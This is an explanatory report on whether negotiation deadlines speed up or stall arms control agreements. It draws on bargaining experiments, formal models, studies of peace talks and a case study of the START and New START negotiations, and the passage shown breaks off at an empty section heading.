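# Do negotiation deadlines speed up or stall technology arms control agreements?

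## What a negotiation deadline is

A negotiation deadline is a date by which governments intend, or need, to finish an agreement. Such dates are common in talks on arms control, climate and trade, and officials have begun to announce them for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 December 2009 before the two sides had agreed on a replacement. They signed its successor, New START, four months later, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited the world's governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines, although no such treaty yet existed. At that meeting 122 states signed the ban, according to the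 Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

The word "deadline" covers dates that work quite differently, which makes them easy to confuse. The START date came from the 15-year term that American and Soviet negotiators had given the treaty, and was not chosen to hurry anyone. Axworthy, by contrast, meant to hurry people. In a speech that Canada's Privy Council Office published, the prime minister explained that it was not good enough to end the landmine problem "at some distant future date".

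### The stages of a treaty

Most governments follow the treaty-making rules in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains the main terms.

A negotiation starts with a mandate, a decision by a group of states to negotiate on a subject in a particular forum. A mandate may include a date but often does not. On 10 December 1996, the UN General Assembly backed the landmine talks by 155 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, in a resolution that called for an agreement "as soon as possible" but set no date, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*. By late November 2026, states had not yet agreed on a mandate for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still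 calling on them to launch negotiations on a binding treaty, according to *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Then a chairperson or an interested government usually writes a draft text, and the other delegations amend it, adding and dropping provisions. Austria had circulated a draft landmine treaty by November 1996, but the text that experts discussed the following February and the next two drafts included no help for people injured by mines. Supporters of such help got it into the treaty later.

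Adoption is the formal act that fixes the wording. Signature can follow within a day or after months. For most major treaties, a state that has signed is not yet bound by the terms. It must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join.

A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it. After signing, a government has time to win approval at home, which in the United States means the consent of the Senate, and to pass any laws the treaty requires.

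A treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force. Treaties among many states commonly require a fixed number of ratifications first, and some require them from a particular category of state. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications and then a six-month wait. If a treaty doesn't set a rule for entry into force, every state that negotiated it has to consent before it binds any of them. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime, which is sometimes useful because the wait can be long. A conference adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980.

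The same stages took the following amounts of time in the landmine and New START talks. The New START dates come from the Congressional Research Service, the Arms Control Association's *New START to Be Signed April 8* and an archived reference article, *New START*.

| Stage | Landmine treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to negotiate | 10 December 1996 | April 2009 |
| Final text | 18 September 1997 | 26 March 2010 |
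| Signature | 3 December 1997 | 8 April 2010 |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 5 February 2011 |

"Finished on time" can refer to any of these rows. New START was signed four months after START expired and entered into force fourteen months after. On the eve of the expiry, the two presidents declared in the White House's *Joint Statement by the President of the United States of America* (2009) that they wanted the new treaty to enter into force "at the earliest possible date", which specified the last stage but set no date for it. Accounts of Axworthy's challenge also differ on the stage. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's history, he asked governments to adopt a treaty by October 1997, while the Canadian prime minister recalled a challenge to sign one in December. Governments did both, so the difference did no harm.

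The wording of a deadline could matter more for AI. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged UN member states to "develop" a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) uses "establish" instead. A draft still under negotiation in November 2027 might count as developing a framework, whereas "establish" suggests safeguards already in operation. Neither verb specifies a stage, so people could disagree in good faith about whether governments had met the deadline.

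An adopted treaty may be incomplete. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. In November 2026, countries were still negotiating an annex on how they share dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines and treatments. The assembly is due to consider the annex in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

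### Four kinds of date

A *target date* is a date that negotiators or others announce for finishing an agreement, with no automatic consequence if it passes. The WHO's May 2027 date comes from the states that are negotiating. The one-year date for an AI framework comes from an official who can urge governments to act but cannot make them. When a target date passes, the talks may continue, stop or get a new date. The New START negotiators kept talking through a year of what the Arms Control Association called "missed deadlines". A government can also support the goal but refuse the date. At the Ottawa conference of October 1996, the United States was among 50 countries that pledged to reach a landmine agreement, but it would not accept a formal deadline, according to a Wilson Center summary of a talk by the scholar Christopher Kirkey.

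An *expiry date* is a date on which an existing treaty, truce or legal authority lapses unless someone acts. The negotiators of the earlier agreement usually set it, often many years in advance, and the governments that face it may have had no say. START required its parties to meet at least a year before it expired to consider a five-year extension. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two governments could have extended START while they negotiated, extended and amended it, replaced it with something less formal, or let it lapse. An expiry date differs from a target date in that the old obligations legally end if nobody acts.

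A *forcing event* is a meeting on a fixed date at which the public expects leaders to announce a result, such as a summit or a review conference (a periodic meeting of a treaty's members). The host or an organisation's calendar sets the date, and the negotiators have to work to it. If the meeting ends without a deal, no law changes, but the leaders have no result to announce and the next meeting may be years away. They can announce something smaller instead. The Barbados summit, for example, ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, states often choose the label "declaration" to signal that they do not intend to create binding obligations.

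An *ultimatum* is a deadline that one side sets, threatening to act if the other does not agree by then. A government that promises new sanctions unless its opponent signs by 1 June has issued one. If the opponent does not sign, the government has to carry out the threat or back down in public, so the deadline also puts pressure on the side that set it.

A deadline can be of more than one kind. Axworthy announced a target date for a treaty and, at the same time, a signing conference that served as a forcing event. He did so without the other governments' agreement, but the deadline was not an ultimatum because states that stayed away faced no penalty. An expiry date becomes an ultimatum if one party says it will let the treaty lapse unless the other makes a concession.

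### Who can let a date pass

How much a deadline matters to a government depends on its *disagreement outcome*, which is what it is left with if the date passes without a deal. The two sides may view that outcome differently. As START neared expiration, some American critics of arms control argued that the United States would do better without treaty limits, while some Russians still felt threatened by American weapons and valued the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service.

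Treaty expiry dates also differ in what limits remain once they pass. When START expired in December 2009, the two countries lost its inspections and data exchanges, but a looser 2002 agreement still committed them to come down to at most 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. When New START expired in February 2026, no such agreement remained. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

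Voting rules matter as much, because under a *consensus rule* any one participating state can block a decision. The Vienna Convention requires all the states that drew up a treaty text to consent to its adoption, except at international conferences, where two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Disarmament bodies have often preferred consensus. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva both use it.

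Under a consensus rule, a state that is content with what happens if talks fail can let the deadline pass without even saying no. In *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, Rebecca Johnson (2013) listed ways to delay: holding out for a perfect moment that never arrives, holding up a proposal with requests for definitions and inquiries, or sending it back and forth between committees.

The other states can respond with a *change of forum*, moving the blocked negotiation to a body or group of states where the blocking state has no veto. Johnson calls this a "bypass operation" or, in its more dramatic form, "leap-frogging". Her main examples are the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, which like-minded governments negotiated outside the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament. However, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and the states that stay out may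 be the ones with the most weapons. The United States, China and Russia only observed the signing of the landmine treaty in Ottawa. Johnson accepts that opposition from heavily armed powers may weaken such treaties, but she argues that those powers can no longer stop others from concluding them.

### A scale for comparing cases

Each date in the record has one of five outcomes:

1. Met, with the hard parts included.
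2. Met by a *thin agreement*, a text that negotiators finished on time by leaving out or postponing the hard parts.
3. Late by under a year.
4. Late by a year or more.
5. Never.

The results are not ordered by merit, because a comprehensive treaty that is eight months late may be much better than a limited one that is on time.

To keep cases comparable, this report counts a negotiation as finished when states settle the final text, which means adoption for a treaty among many states and signature for one between two. It leaves out ratification, which depends on parliaments that the negotiators do not control. It measures lateness from the first target date announced, even if that date is later postponed. By these rules New START was less than a year late, although fourteen months passed between the end of the previous treaty and New START's entry into force.

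The "hard parts" are the provisions that the negotiating states disputed, and identifying them takes some judgement. Verification was one in the landmine talks. At a meeting in Bonn in April 1997, some governments held that detailed verification was essential, while others thought a clear prohibition mattered more. The scale doesn't measure which states join a treaty, so a deadline can count as met even if the main military powers reject the treaty. A rating of "never" is provisional if the talks could still be revived.

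A date *speeds up* a negotiation if it leads states to settle a text, including the hard parts, sooner than they otherwise would have. On this scale, a case that would have ended at step 4 ends at step 3 or step 1 instead. A date *stalls* a negotiation if it delays the text or prevents one. That could happen if delegations held back their concessions until the final night and then ran out of time to write them down, or if governments gave up because they had publicly failed to meet the date. A move from step 3 to step 2 is neither, because states get a text sooner but with less in it, and whatever they postponed needs its own date, as with the pandemic annex.

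Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened without the date, which nobody can observe. The step on which a case ends is therefore weak evidence by itself. Governments may announce a date because they already expect to finish, in which case a treaty signed on time would be little evidence of the date's effect. They may also announce one because talks are going badly, and then the date would be blamed for a failure that would have happened anyway. A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter can give some pairs of bargainers a deadline and others none.

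## What bargaining experiments and models show about deadlines

Bargainers tend to settle in the last moments before a deadline, a tendency economists call the *deadline effect*. It appears in laboratory experiments, pay talks and lawsuits. The effect describes only when people settle. The deadline may have brought a last-day deal forward, or it may have given both sides a reason to wait.

### How many deals come at the last moment

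Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker drew on four laboratory experiments in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988). Pairs of anonymous bargainers exchanged offers and messages by computer about how to divide lottery tickets for a prize. If a pair had not agreed when time ran out, both got nothing. Agreements bunched in the final seconds, a pattern the researchers named the deadline effect. When they varied the details of the game, the terms of the deals changed much more than their timing did.

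Settlements in real negotiations also cluster near the deadline, though less sharply. Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, studied 5,002 US labour contract talks and found that 31% settled on the deadline, the day the old contract ran out. In Gerald Williams's 1983 study of a sample of Arizona civil cases, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites those figures as background to its own experiment. Lawyers do much of their preparation shortly before a trial, so some of those late settlements may have come from what they learned rather than from a wish to hold out.

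Six NBA role players (regulars who are not stars) signed contract extensions in the week before a deadline of 20 October 2025, according to Front Office Sports' *$20 Million Per Year Becoming New Baseline for NBA Role Players*. This count leaves out players who reached the deadline without a deal, so it can't give a success rate. Xin Nong and Weijing Huang's *Bargaining with a Deadline* (2026) examines bargaining in the league.

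### Why a bad alternative makes people settle

A simple example shows how the disagreement outcome matters. Suppose that two governments can settle now, which gives each of them a result worth 50. If one of them holds out, it gets 60 if the other side yields, which happens with probability p. If the other side doesn't yield, the date passes and the government that held out gets its disagreement outcome, d. On average, holding out is worth 60p + d(1 − p). This is more than 50 when

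p > (50 − d) / (60 − d).

If a government's payoff from failed talks (d) is 40, it does better by holding out when the probability that its opponent gives way (p) is more than 1/2. If d is 0, it does better only when p is more than 5/6. A government facing a disaster if the talks fail therefore has to be very confident that its opponent will give way before it holds out.

The formula also shows why a target date may have little effect. If the date passes without consequences and the talks resume, the disagreement outcome is almost as good as a deal. When d is 48, holding out is the better choice if p is more than 1/6. When d is 50, it is better if there is any chance that the other side will yield. When d is above 50, the government would rather have no deal than the deal on offer.

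The two governments can have different values of d. A government with a disagreement outcome of 40 can rationally hold out against an opponent whose outcome is 0, and the opponent has a reason to yield if it knows this. A deadline that hurts only one side therefore gives the other a bargaining advantage.

The example takes p as given, although p depends on an opponent who is making a similar calculation. It also has only one moment of decision, so it can't explain why people who end up settling wait until the last day.

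### The Fuchs and Skrzypacz model

In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information* (2013), William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz model a seller who makes offers to a buyer until a fixed date. Only the buyer knows what the item is worth to them. The seller is like a government that wants a concession from a rival but can't tell how much the rival values a treaty.

The seller can change the price at any time and can't commit to a price in advance. Buyers who value the item most lose the most by waiting, so they accept first. If a buyer refuses, the seller learns that the buyer's value is probably lower than she had hoped and cuts the price. The price therefore falls gradually before the deadline, and deals happen a few at a time.

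At the deadline, the buyer can no longer wait for a better price, so the seller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the remaining buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and k, and both sides get nothing without a deal. A buyer accepts a price x if their value is above x, so the seller's expected revenue is proportional to x(k − x), which is highest at x = k/2. Half of the remaining buyers accept that price at the same moment, producing a burst of deals at the deadline.

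Applying the same reasoning backwards from the deadline gives the whole path. Let r be the yearly rate at which both sides discount the future and s the number of years left. Because the seller can't commit to a price, the expectation that she will cut it later weakens her position, and she ends up with no more than she would get by staying silent until the deadline and then making one final offer. Her price at every moment is therefore (k/2)e^(−rs). A buyer is willing to accept now only if the price isn't falling fast enough to be worth waiting for. This requires k to shrink at a proportional rate of 2re^(rs) a year.

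Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the discount rate is 10%. With a deadline one year away, the price starts at about 45 and falls to 40.5 by the last day. Solving the model for this case and two variations gives these chances for the outcome:

| Deadline | What each side gets without a deal | Deal before the deadline | Deal at the deadline | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
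| 1 year | Nothing | 19.0% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 1 year | A quarter of the buyer's value | 20.8% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| 3 years | Nothing | 50.3% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The top two rows differ only in the disagreement outcome. The worse outcome raises the chance of a deal from 52.5% to 59.5%, and the share of deals made at the last moment from 60% to 68%. Fuchs and Skrzypacz proved that this pattern holds generally. Both increases come mainly from the final offer. A seller who gets nothing without a deal is keener to sell, so she sets a price that half of the remaining buyers accept. When each side keeps a quarter of the buyer's value without a deal, she sets a price that only 40% accept.

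More buyers reach a deal with a three-year deadline than with a shorter one, because the seller has longer to lower her price. But a deal in the third year is worth less to both sides than the same deal today. Fuchs and Skrzypacz found that a later deadline can raise or lower the total value the two sides get.

The model makes the strong assumptions that only the seller makes offers, there is one issue, and nobody can move the deadline. But it shows that two sensible parties may wait until the last day to make a deal, and sometimes fail to make one, just because one doesn't know what the other would accept.

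### Other reasons to wait

Negotiators can also have reason to wait when neither side has private information. An offer made at the last moment leaves the other side time only to accept or reject it, so both sides want to make the last offer. *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control* (Ma and Manove, 1993) models negotiations in which offers take an unpredictable amount of time to arrive. The players stall early on, exchange and reject offers later, and reach any agreement near the deadline. Sometimes they miss the deadline because an offer arrives too late. Treaty conferences have similar delays when a delegation has to send a new text to its capital and wait for instructions.

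Fanning (2016), in *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, offered a different explanation. Some bargainers will never accept less than a certain amount. A flexible bargainer can gain by imitating them, since the other side may give in to a demand that looks fixed. Neither side knows exactly when the deadline will arrive, and each risks missing it by holding out as it approaches. In treaty talks, a government might declare a "red line" that it would actually give up, but it would gain nothing from the declaration by giving up the line early.

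Rejecting an offer can also make later concessions harder. Gneezy and his co-authors cited a model by Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann in which a player who rejects an offer becomes committed not to accept a poorer one later. In that model, too, negotiators put off agreement until the deadline. A minister who has publicly turned down an offer faces much the same constraint.

Whether a later deadline helps depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is private information, more time helps because offers and refusals gradually show what each side wants. More time helps less if each side is trying to speak last, since both will wait until the new deadline. A late deal fits all of the explanations, so it can't show which one caused the delay.

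### Experiments that change the deadline

Researchers can learn more by giving otherwise similar bargainers different deadlines, as Gneezy and his co-authors did. In each pair, a proposer offered a responder part of a pot of 25 tokens, each worth five cents. If the responder refused, the proposer could raise the offer or walk away, leaving both with nothing. Some pairs had no time limit, some had three minutes and some had one minute. The 96 participants each played 25 rounds and were randomly paired again every round.

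A purely selfish proposer with no deadline would keep raising the offer until they had only one token left, because one token is better than none. With a deadline, the proposer could wait until the last second and offer almost nothing. Real people were less extreme, but the deadline still moved money from the responder to the proposer. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with three minutes and 10.5 with one minute.

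The deadline also kept some pairs from reaching a deal. Based on the number of agreements in each condition, about 13% of rounds without a deadline failed, compared with 20% of rounds with a three-minute deadline and 22% with a one-minute deadline.

In another version, the proposer could turn to a second responder if talks with the first broke down. The average accepted offer fell to 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with one, so having an alternative strengthened the proposer in both cases. A change of forum might similarly strengthen states facing a veto.

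In *Bargaining under Time Pressure from Deadlines* (2019), Emin Karagözoğlu and Martin Kocher tested how deadlines affect bargainers who can appeal to different ideas of a fair split. In their experiment, 360 students at Bilkent University in Turkey worked in pairs, playing the heads of two departments who had to share a salary budget. Each pair first took a general knowledge quiz. The experimenters told them that in the past the better performer had received 14,000 points out of 21,000 and the other 7,000. The budget had since changed to either 15,000 or 27,000 points. The better performer could appeal to the old two-thirds share, and the other to an equal split. Each pair bargained once, by computer, and had either ten minutes or 90 seconds to agree, though a few had only 45 seconds. If they failed to agree, both earned nothing from the bargaining.

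With ten minutes to bargain, 4 of 89 pairs (4.5%) failed to agree. The failure rate rose to 31.4% (22 of 70 pairs) with 90 seconds and 38.1% with 45 seconds. The pairs with 90 seconds still made about five proposals each, so the short deadline did not simply stop them from exchanging offers. They began as far apart as the other pairs and conceded about as much when they agreed. They seem not to have adjusted to the shorter deadline, and some ran out of time while still bargaining at the usual pace.

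Among pairs that reached agreement, those with 90 seconds took 78 seconds on average, and those with ten minutes took 395. So the shorter deadline sped up the deals that happened and prevented others. Half of the agreements under the 90-second deadline came in the last five seconds, against 31% under the ten-minute deadline. As a share of all pairs, including those that failed to agree, the figures were 34% and 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shorter deadline seemed to increase failures more among pairs whose opening proposals were far apart, but the evidence for this was weaker.

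These results go against much of the earlier research. In their meta-analysis, *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) found that high time pressure made negotiators concede and cooperate more and made agreement more likely. These effects were weaker against tough, inflexible opponents, and the effect on strategy was also weaker in complex negotiations. Those exceptions partly explain the difference, since Karagözoğlu and Kocher deliberately gave their pairs two conflicting ideas of what was fair. They also suspected that the damage would be greatest among people with little bargaining experience, and each of their pairs had only one try.

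The bargainers' attitude also matters. Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, used a task in which two sides could reach a deal that was good for both if they shared enough about what they wanted. Time pressure made bargainers who cared only about their own result more competitive. They exchanged less information, failed to agree more often and reached poorer deals. Bargainers with a cooperative attitude did well with or without time pressure. The same deadline could therefore help two governments that already want a joint solution and hurt two that don't.

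Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, compared people who bargained for themselves with representatives who had to answer to a group. Time pressure made people bargaining for themselves less competitive and more likely to reach agreement, but it made representatives more competitive and more likely to deadlock. Diplomats are representatives, so this is probably the most worrying laboratory finding for anyone who hopes that a tight deadline will produce a treaty.

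### Whether to tell the other side

*Myopic Prediction, Self-Destructive Secrecy* (2004), by the psychologist Don Moore, found that negotiators did better when the other side knew about their final deadline. Moore's participants had expected that revealing it would weaken them, and negotiators often think they should keep a deadline secret. A final deadline ends the talks for both parties, so an opponent who knows about it hurries too, while an opponent who doesn't know keeps conceding slowly.

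Secret deadlines look much worse in theory. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan modelled two parties that each have a private deadline. The only stable outcome is for both to wait until one reaches its deadline and concedes everything, because any earlier offer would reveal that the party making it was short of time. People did make early offers in every experiment above, so the model is best read as an account of the incentive to hide weakness.

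Governments usually announce their target dates, but they can still hide how much they mind missing one. For example, a government facing an election may badly want a signing ceremony by a certain month, while its counterpart has no such need.

Ettore Damiano, Hao Li and Wing Suen modelled how far away a deadline should be when two sides may disagree partly because each has information the other lacks. In the model, delay is harmful but lets the information come out. They found that allowing time for negotiation is worthwhile only if the initial chance of disagreement is neither too high nor too low. In that range, the best deadline is the shortest one that leaves enough time for the information to come out, and this deadline is later when disagreement is more likely. By this reasoning, a deadline for a treaty with technical disputes about inspection would be too early if it came before the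 experts had done their work.

### Peace negotiations over territory

Apart from statistical studies of how long treaties take, the closest evidence on states comes from peace talks. Pinfari (2010), in *Time to Agree*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, compared 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. Many mediators in such conflicts set deadlines because they believe a fixed limit makes the parties more pragmatic. Pinfari examined both these artificial deadlines and practical ones, which arise from circumstances, and assessed how much of the dispute each agreement covered and how long it lasted.

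The study used fuzzy-set analysis. The researcher scores each case from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs to a category, such as "talks under high time pressure" or "durable agreement", and then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly go with an outcome. This method suits a set of 68 cases in which several causes may work together. It doesn't estimate how much an extra month would change the odds of success, and its results depend on how well the researcher scores the cases.

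High time pressure occurred with both broad and limited agreements, so it didn't reliably produce either. But in *Time to Agree*, a journal article based on the same research, Pinfari (2011) found durable settlements only where the parties had faced little or no time pressure. This harm mattered most when many issues were at stake and when decision-making within the parties was complex.

Four cases help explain why. In Bougainville, an island whose rebels fought the government of Papua New Guinea, New Zealand hosted talks from 1997 and rejected deadlines. The rebel factions had time to reach agreements among themselves before the official negotiations. Pinfari found a similar process behind the 2004 agreement in Casamance, a region of Senegal. Factions on the same side need time to agree with each other, and a mediator's deadline may come before they have done so.

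The other two were summits at which American mediators kept the parties in one place and put them under extreme time pressure in the final days. The 1995 talks in Dayton, Ohio, ended the war in Bosnia, while the 2000 talks between Israel and the Palestinians at Camp David ended without a deal. Pinfari concluded that time pressure works in such talks only when the mediator applies it to a narrow, well-defined deadlock, such as a dispute over one boundary, rather than to a whole conflict.

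As with treaties, mediators may set more deadlines in talks that are already stuck, and the resulting agreements might have been fragile anyway. Pinfari's four close studies trace how the pressure affected the participants, which reduces this doubt but can't remove it. Ending a war also differs from limiting weapons in peacetime. Many of the conflicts involved rebel movements that could return to fighting. "Durable" meant that the settlement held, and whether an arms treaty held would depend partly on whether states could check each other's compliance.

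### Ways a date could speed up or stall talks

Each of the findings above suggests something that might happen in treaty negotiations.

| Effect on talks | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | Failure becomes more costly, so fewer states gamble on the other side yielding | The worked example; Fuchs and Skrzypacz |
| Speeds up | Negotiators concede more as time runs short, mainly on simple subjects | Stuhlmacher and colleagues |
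| Speeds up | Both sides know when the talks end and adjust their pace | Moore |
| Speeds up | A last push settles one remaining dispute | Pinfari on Dayton |
| Stalls | Each side saves its concessions for the end, and some run out of time | Ma and Manove; Karagözoğlu and Kocher |
| Stalls | Flexible governments pose as immovable ones | Fanning |
| Stalls | Delegates become more competitive because they answer to people at home | Mosterd and Rutte |
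| Stalls | Self-interested parties share less information | Carnevale and Lawler |
| Stalls | The date comes before the parties have learned enough to agree | Suen and his co-authors |

A deadline may also produce an agreement that doesn't last, as in the peace talks Pinfari studied. A record of whether deadlines were met or missed would not capture this. A limited agreement could be a sensible response if the parties settle the easy issues on time and give themselves longer for the hard ones, but it might equally let them abandon the hard ones.

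Several of these effects can occur in the same negotiation. A summit could lead two presidents to settle a last disagreement over warhead numbers while leaving their experts too little time to write the inspection rules. The overall effect depends on how much remains in dispute when the pressure starts, so a deadline set at the beginning of talks may have quite different results from one set near the end.

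### From the laboratory to treaty talks

Almost all of the bargainers in these experiments worked in pairs, but a treaty conference may have more than a hundred delegations, each with a veto under a consensus rule. If 100 states each have an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Real decisions are not independent, since states follow their allies and some will not want to block a text alone, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. Still, a deadline that would almost certainly bring two parties to agreement might fail with a hundred. In the worked example, a single state with a disagreement outcome above 50 would be enough to prevent agreement.

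An accepted offer settles the deal in a laboratory, but a minister who accepts one may still lose the ratification vote at home. A government may also prefer to put off an unpopular concession until after an election, whatever deadline the conference has set. The representatives in Mosterd and Rutte's experiment answered to constituents, which makes it more realistic than most, but an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce a ratification debate.

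Experience could make professional negotiators better at using their time. Karagözoğlu and Kocher's students had never faced their problem before, while many diplomats have spent years in the same forum and know when their counterparts' final positions are likely to appear. Diplomats also have weeks or years to negotiate, not 90 seconds. Average failure rates in the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to how often treaties will fail. The direction of the effects is a better guide, especially where researchers have found the same pattern in experiments and among states, as they have with complex subjects.

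Laboratory deadlines differ from diplomatic ones mainly in that they are enforced. The computer stops accepting offers, and participants who haven't agreed go home without the money. Conference chairs can stop the clock, hold another session or announce a new date, and delegations know this when they decide whether to make their final concession. A target date that everyone expects to move is therefore closer to an experiment with no deadline, while a treaty's expiry date is closer to a laboratory deadline unless governments agree to extend the treaty.

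## Treaty expiry as a deadline: START and New START

The United States and Russia have faced the expiry of a nuclear treaty three times since 2009. In December 2009 they let START lapse, and they signed its replacement, New START, four months later. In February 2021 they extended New START two days before it was due to expire. It lapsed in February 2026, and by December 2026 they had not begun to negotiate a successor.

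### The 2009 negotiations

START's 15-year term began in December 1994, so both governments knew when it would end, but the date put little pressure on them until the last year. Russia proposed talks on a successor as early as 2005. Nikita Perfilyev wrote in a 2009 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, that the George W. Bush administration seemed to regard detailed, verifiable treaties as Cold War relics. Preliminary consultations began only in March 2007. They had produced nothing conclusive when the two governments froze them for several months after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, according to Pikayev's *START Follow on Treaty* (2010).

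That left Barack Obama's administration with eight months. In London on 1 April 2009, Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, promised to conclude a new treaty before START expired, which made the expiry date a target too. The original START had taken nine years to negotiate. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, soon said publicly that if the talks went badly, the two sides would look for more time.

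The presidents signed a framework in Moscow on 6 July for a treaty that would limit each side to between 1,500 and 1,675 strategic warheads and between 500 and 1,100 delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry them). The second range was so wide because Russia had proposed 500 and the United States 1,000. The two sides also put off their dispute over American missile defences, as The Washington Times (2009) reported.

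In *NSWG Travel* (2009), a speech he gave after visiting the talks in Geneva, the Republican senator Jon Kyl complained that the administration had spent half the year on this framework and had only recently turned to verification. He noted that the Senate had taken 287 days to approve the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which was two or three pages long, and 429 days to approve START. At the Moscow Treaty's pace, even a treaty signed at the July summit would not have entered into force until the following April. A gap in inspections was therefore almost certain, but Kyl found that the delegations had hardly discussed how to bridge it.

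By the last weeks, most of the open issues concerned how each country would check on the other. START required both sides to share telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. Russia was testing new missiles and the United States was not, so Russia saw the rule as one-sided, according to Collina in *START Stalls; Talks Continue*. The Russians also wanted to remove the American monitors who watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk. They had never used their matching right to monitor an American factory, and that right ended in 2001, after the American factory had stopped making missiles.

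| Issue | American position | Russian position | Result in New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | About 800 | About 550 | 700 deployed, 800 in total |
| Telemetry | Keep sharing it | One-sided and burdensome | The two sides still share some |
| Votkinsk monitors | Valuable to intelligence officials | No longer acceptable | No monitors |
| Missile defence | A matter for other talks | Linked to limits on missiles | A separate non-binding statement from each side |

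On 4 December, a day before START expired, the two governments promised to keep working together "in the spirit of" the treaty. Pikayev, a Russian arms control analyst, read the phrase as a decision to make no specific commitment, legal or political. The American monitors left Votkinsk. Officials then aimed to finish by the end of the year. On the morning of 18 December, when Obama and Medvedev were due to meet at the Copenhagen climate conference, a Russian spokesman suggested that the last questions might take only hours to settle. The presidents left without a deal and set no new date.

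The next advance came through the military, after Gottemoeller enlisted Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, to deal directly with his Russian counterpart, Nikolai Makarov. In mid-January 2010 Mullen and Obama's national security adviser flew to Moscow to work through verification issues, including telemetry, and on 27 January the presidents approved a deal in principle by telephone, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear*.

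Missile defence then delayed the talks again. In a February call, Obama told Medvedev that he would rather walk away than compromise on it, advisers said in Ploughshares' *Obama intervened often in START negotiations*. Russia eventually accepted the separate statements, and the presidents signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April. By then they had discussed it directly 14 times, according to the White House's *Readout of the President's Call with Russian President Medvedev* (2010).

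### Why missing the date cost little

The looser limits of the 2002 Moscow Treaty still applied, although that treaty had relied on START's inspections. Neither government made much use of the freedom that START's expiry gave it. Some American critics had predicted that Russia would let START lapse to deploy the RS-24, a multiple-warhead missile that the treaty arguably prohibited. Russian media had reported plans to deploy the first regiment that December. But when the defence ministry announced its new missiles in November, it did not mention the RS-24, and it announced no plans to deploy it in 2010. Pikayev thought Russia might have deliberately held back to protect the talks, though he allowed that the reasons could have been economic or technical.

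Both governments also wanted the treaty, and a few months' delay did not change that. Russia would soon have to retire most of its old Soviet missiles, and lower limits would save it the cost of replacing them all. The United States wanted to keep track of what Russia was building. Because both sides could tolerate a few months without a treaty, neither had much reason to make its last concession by the expiry date.

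START's lapse mainly weakened verification, because inspections stopped until New START was in force. It also settled the dispute over monitors at Votkinsk in Russia's favour without further bargaining, since the monitors had no right to stay and the new treaty did not bring them back. American officials had begun packing before the expiry because they saw no sign that Russia would change its mind.

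### The Nobel Prize argument

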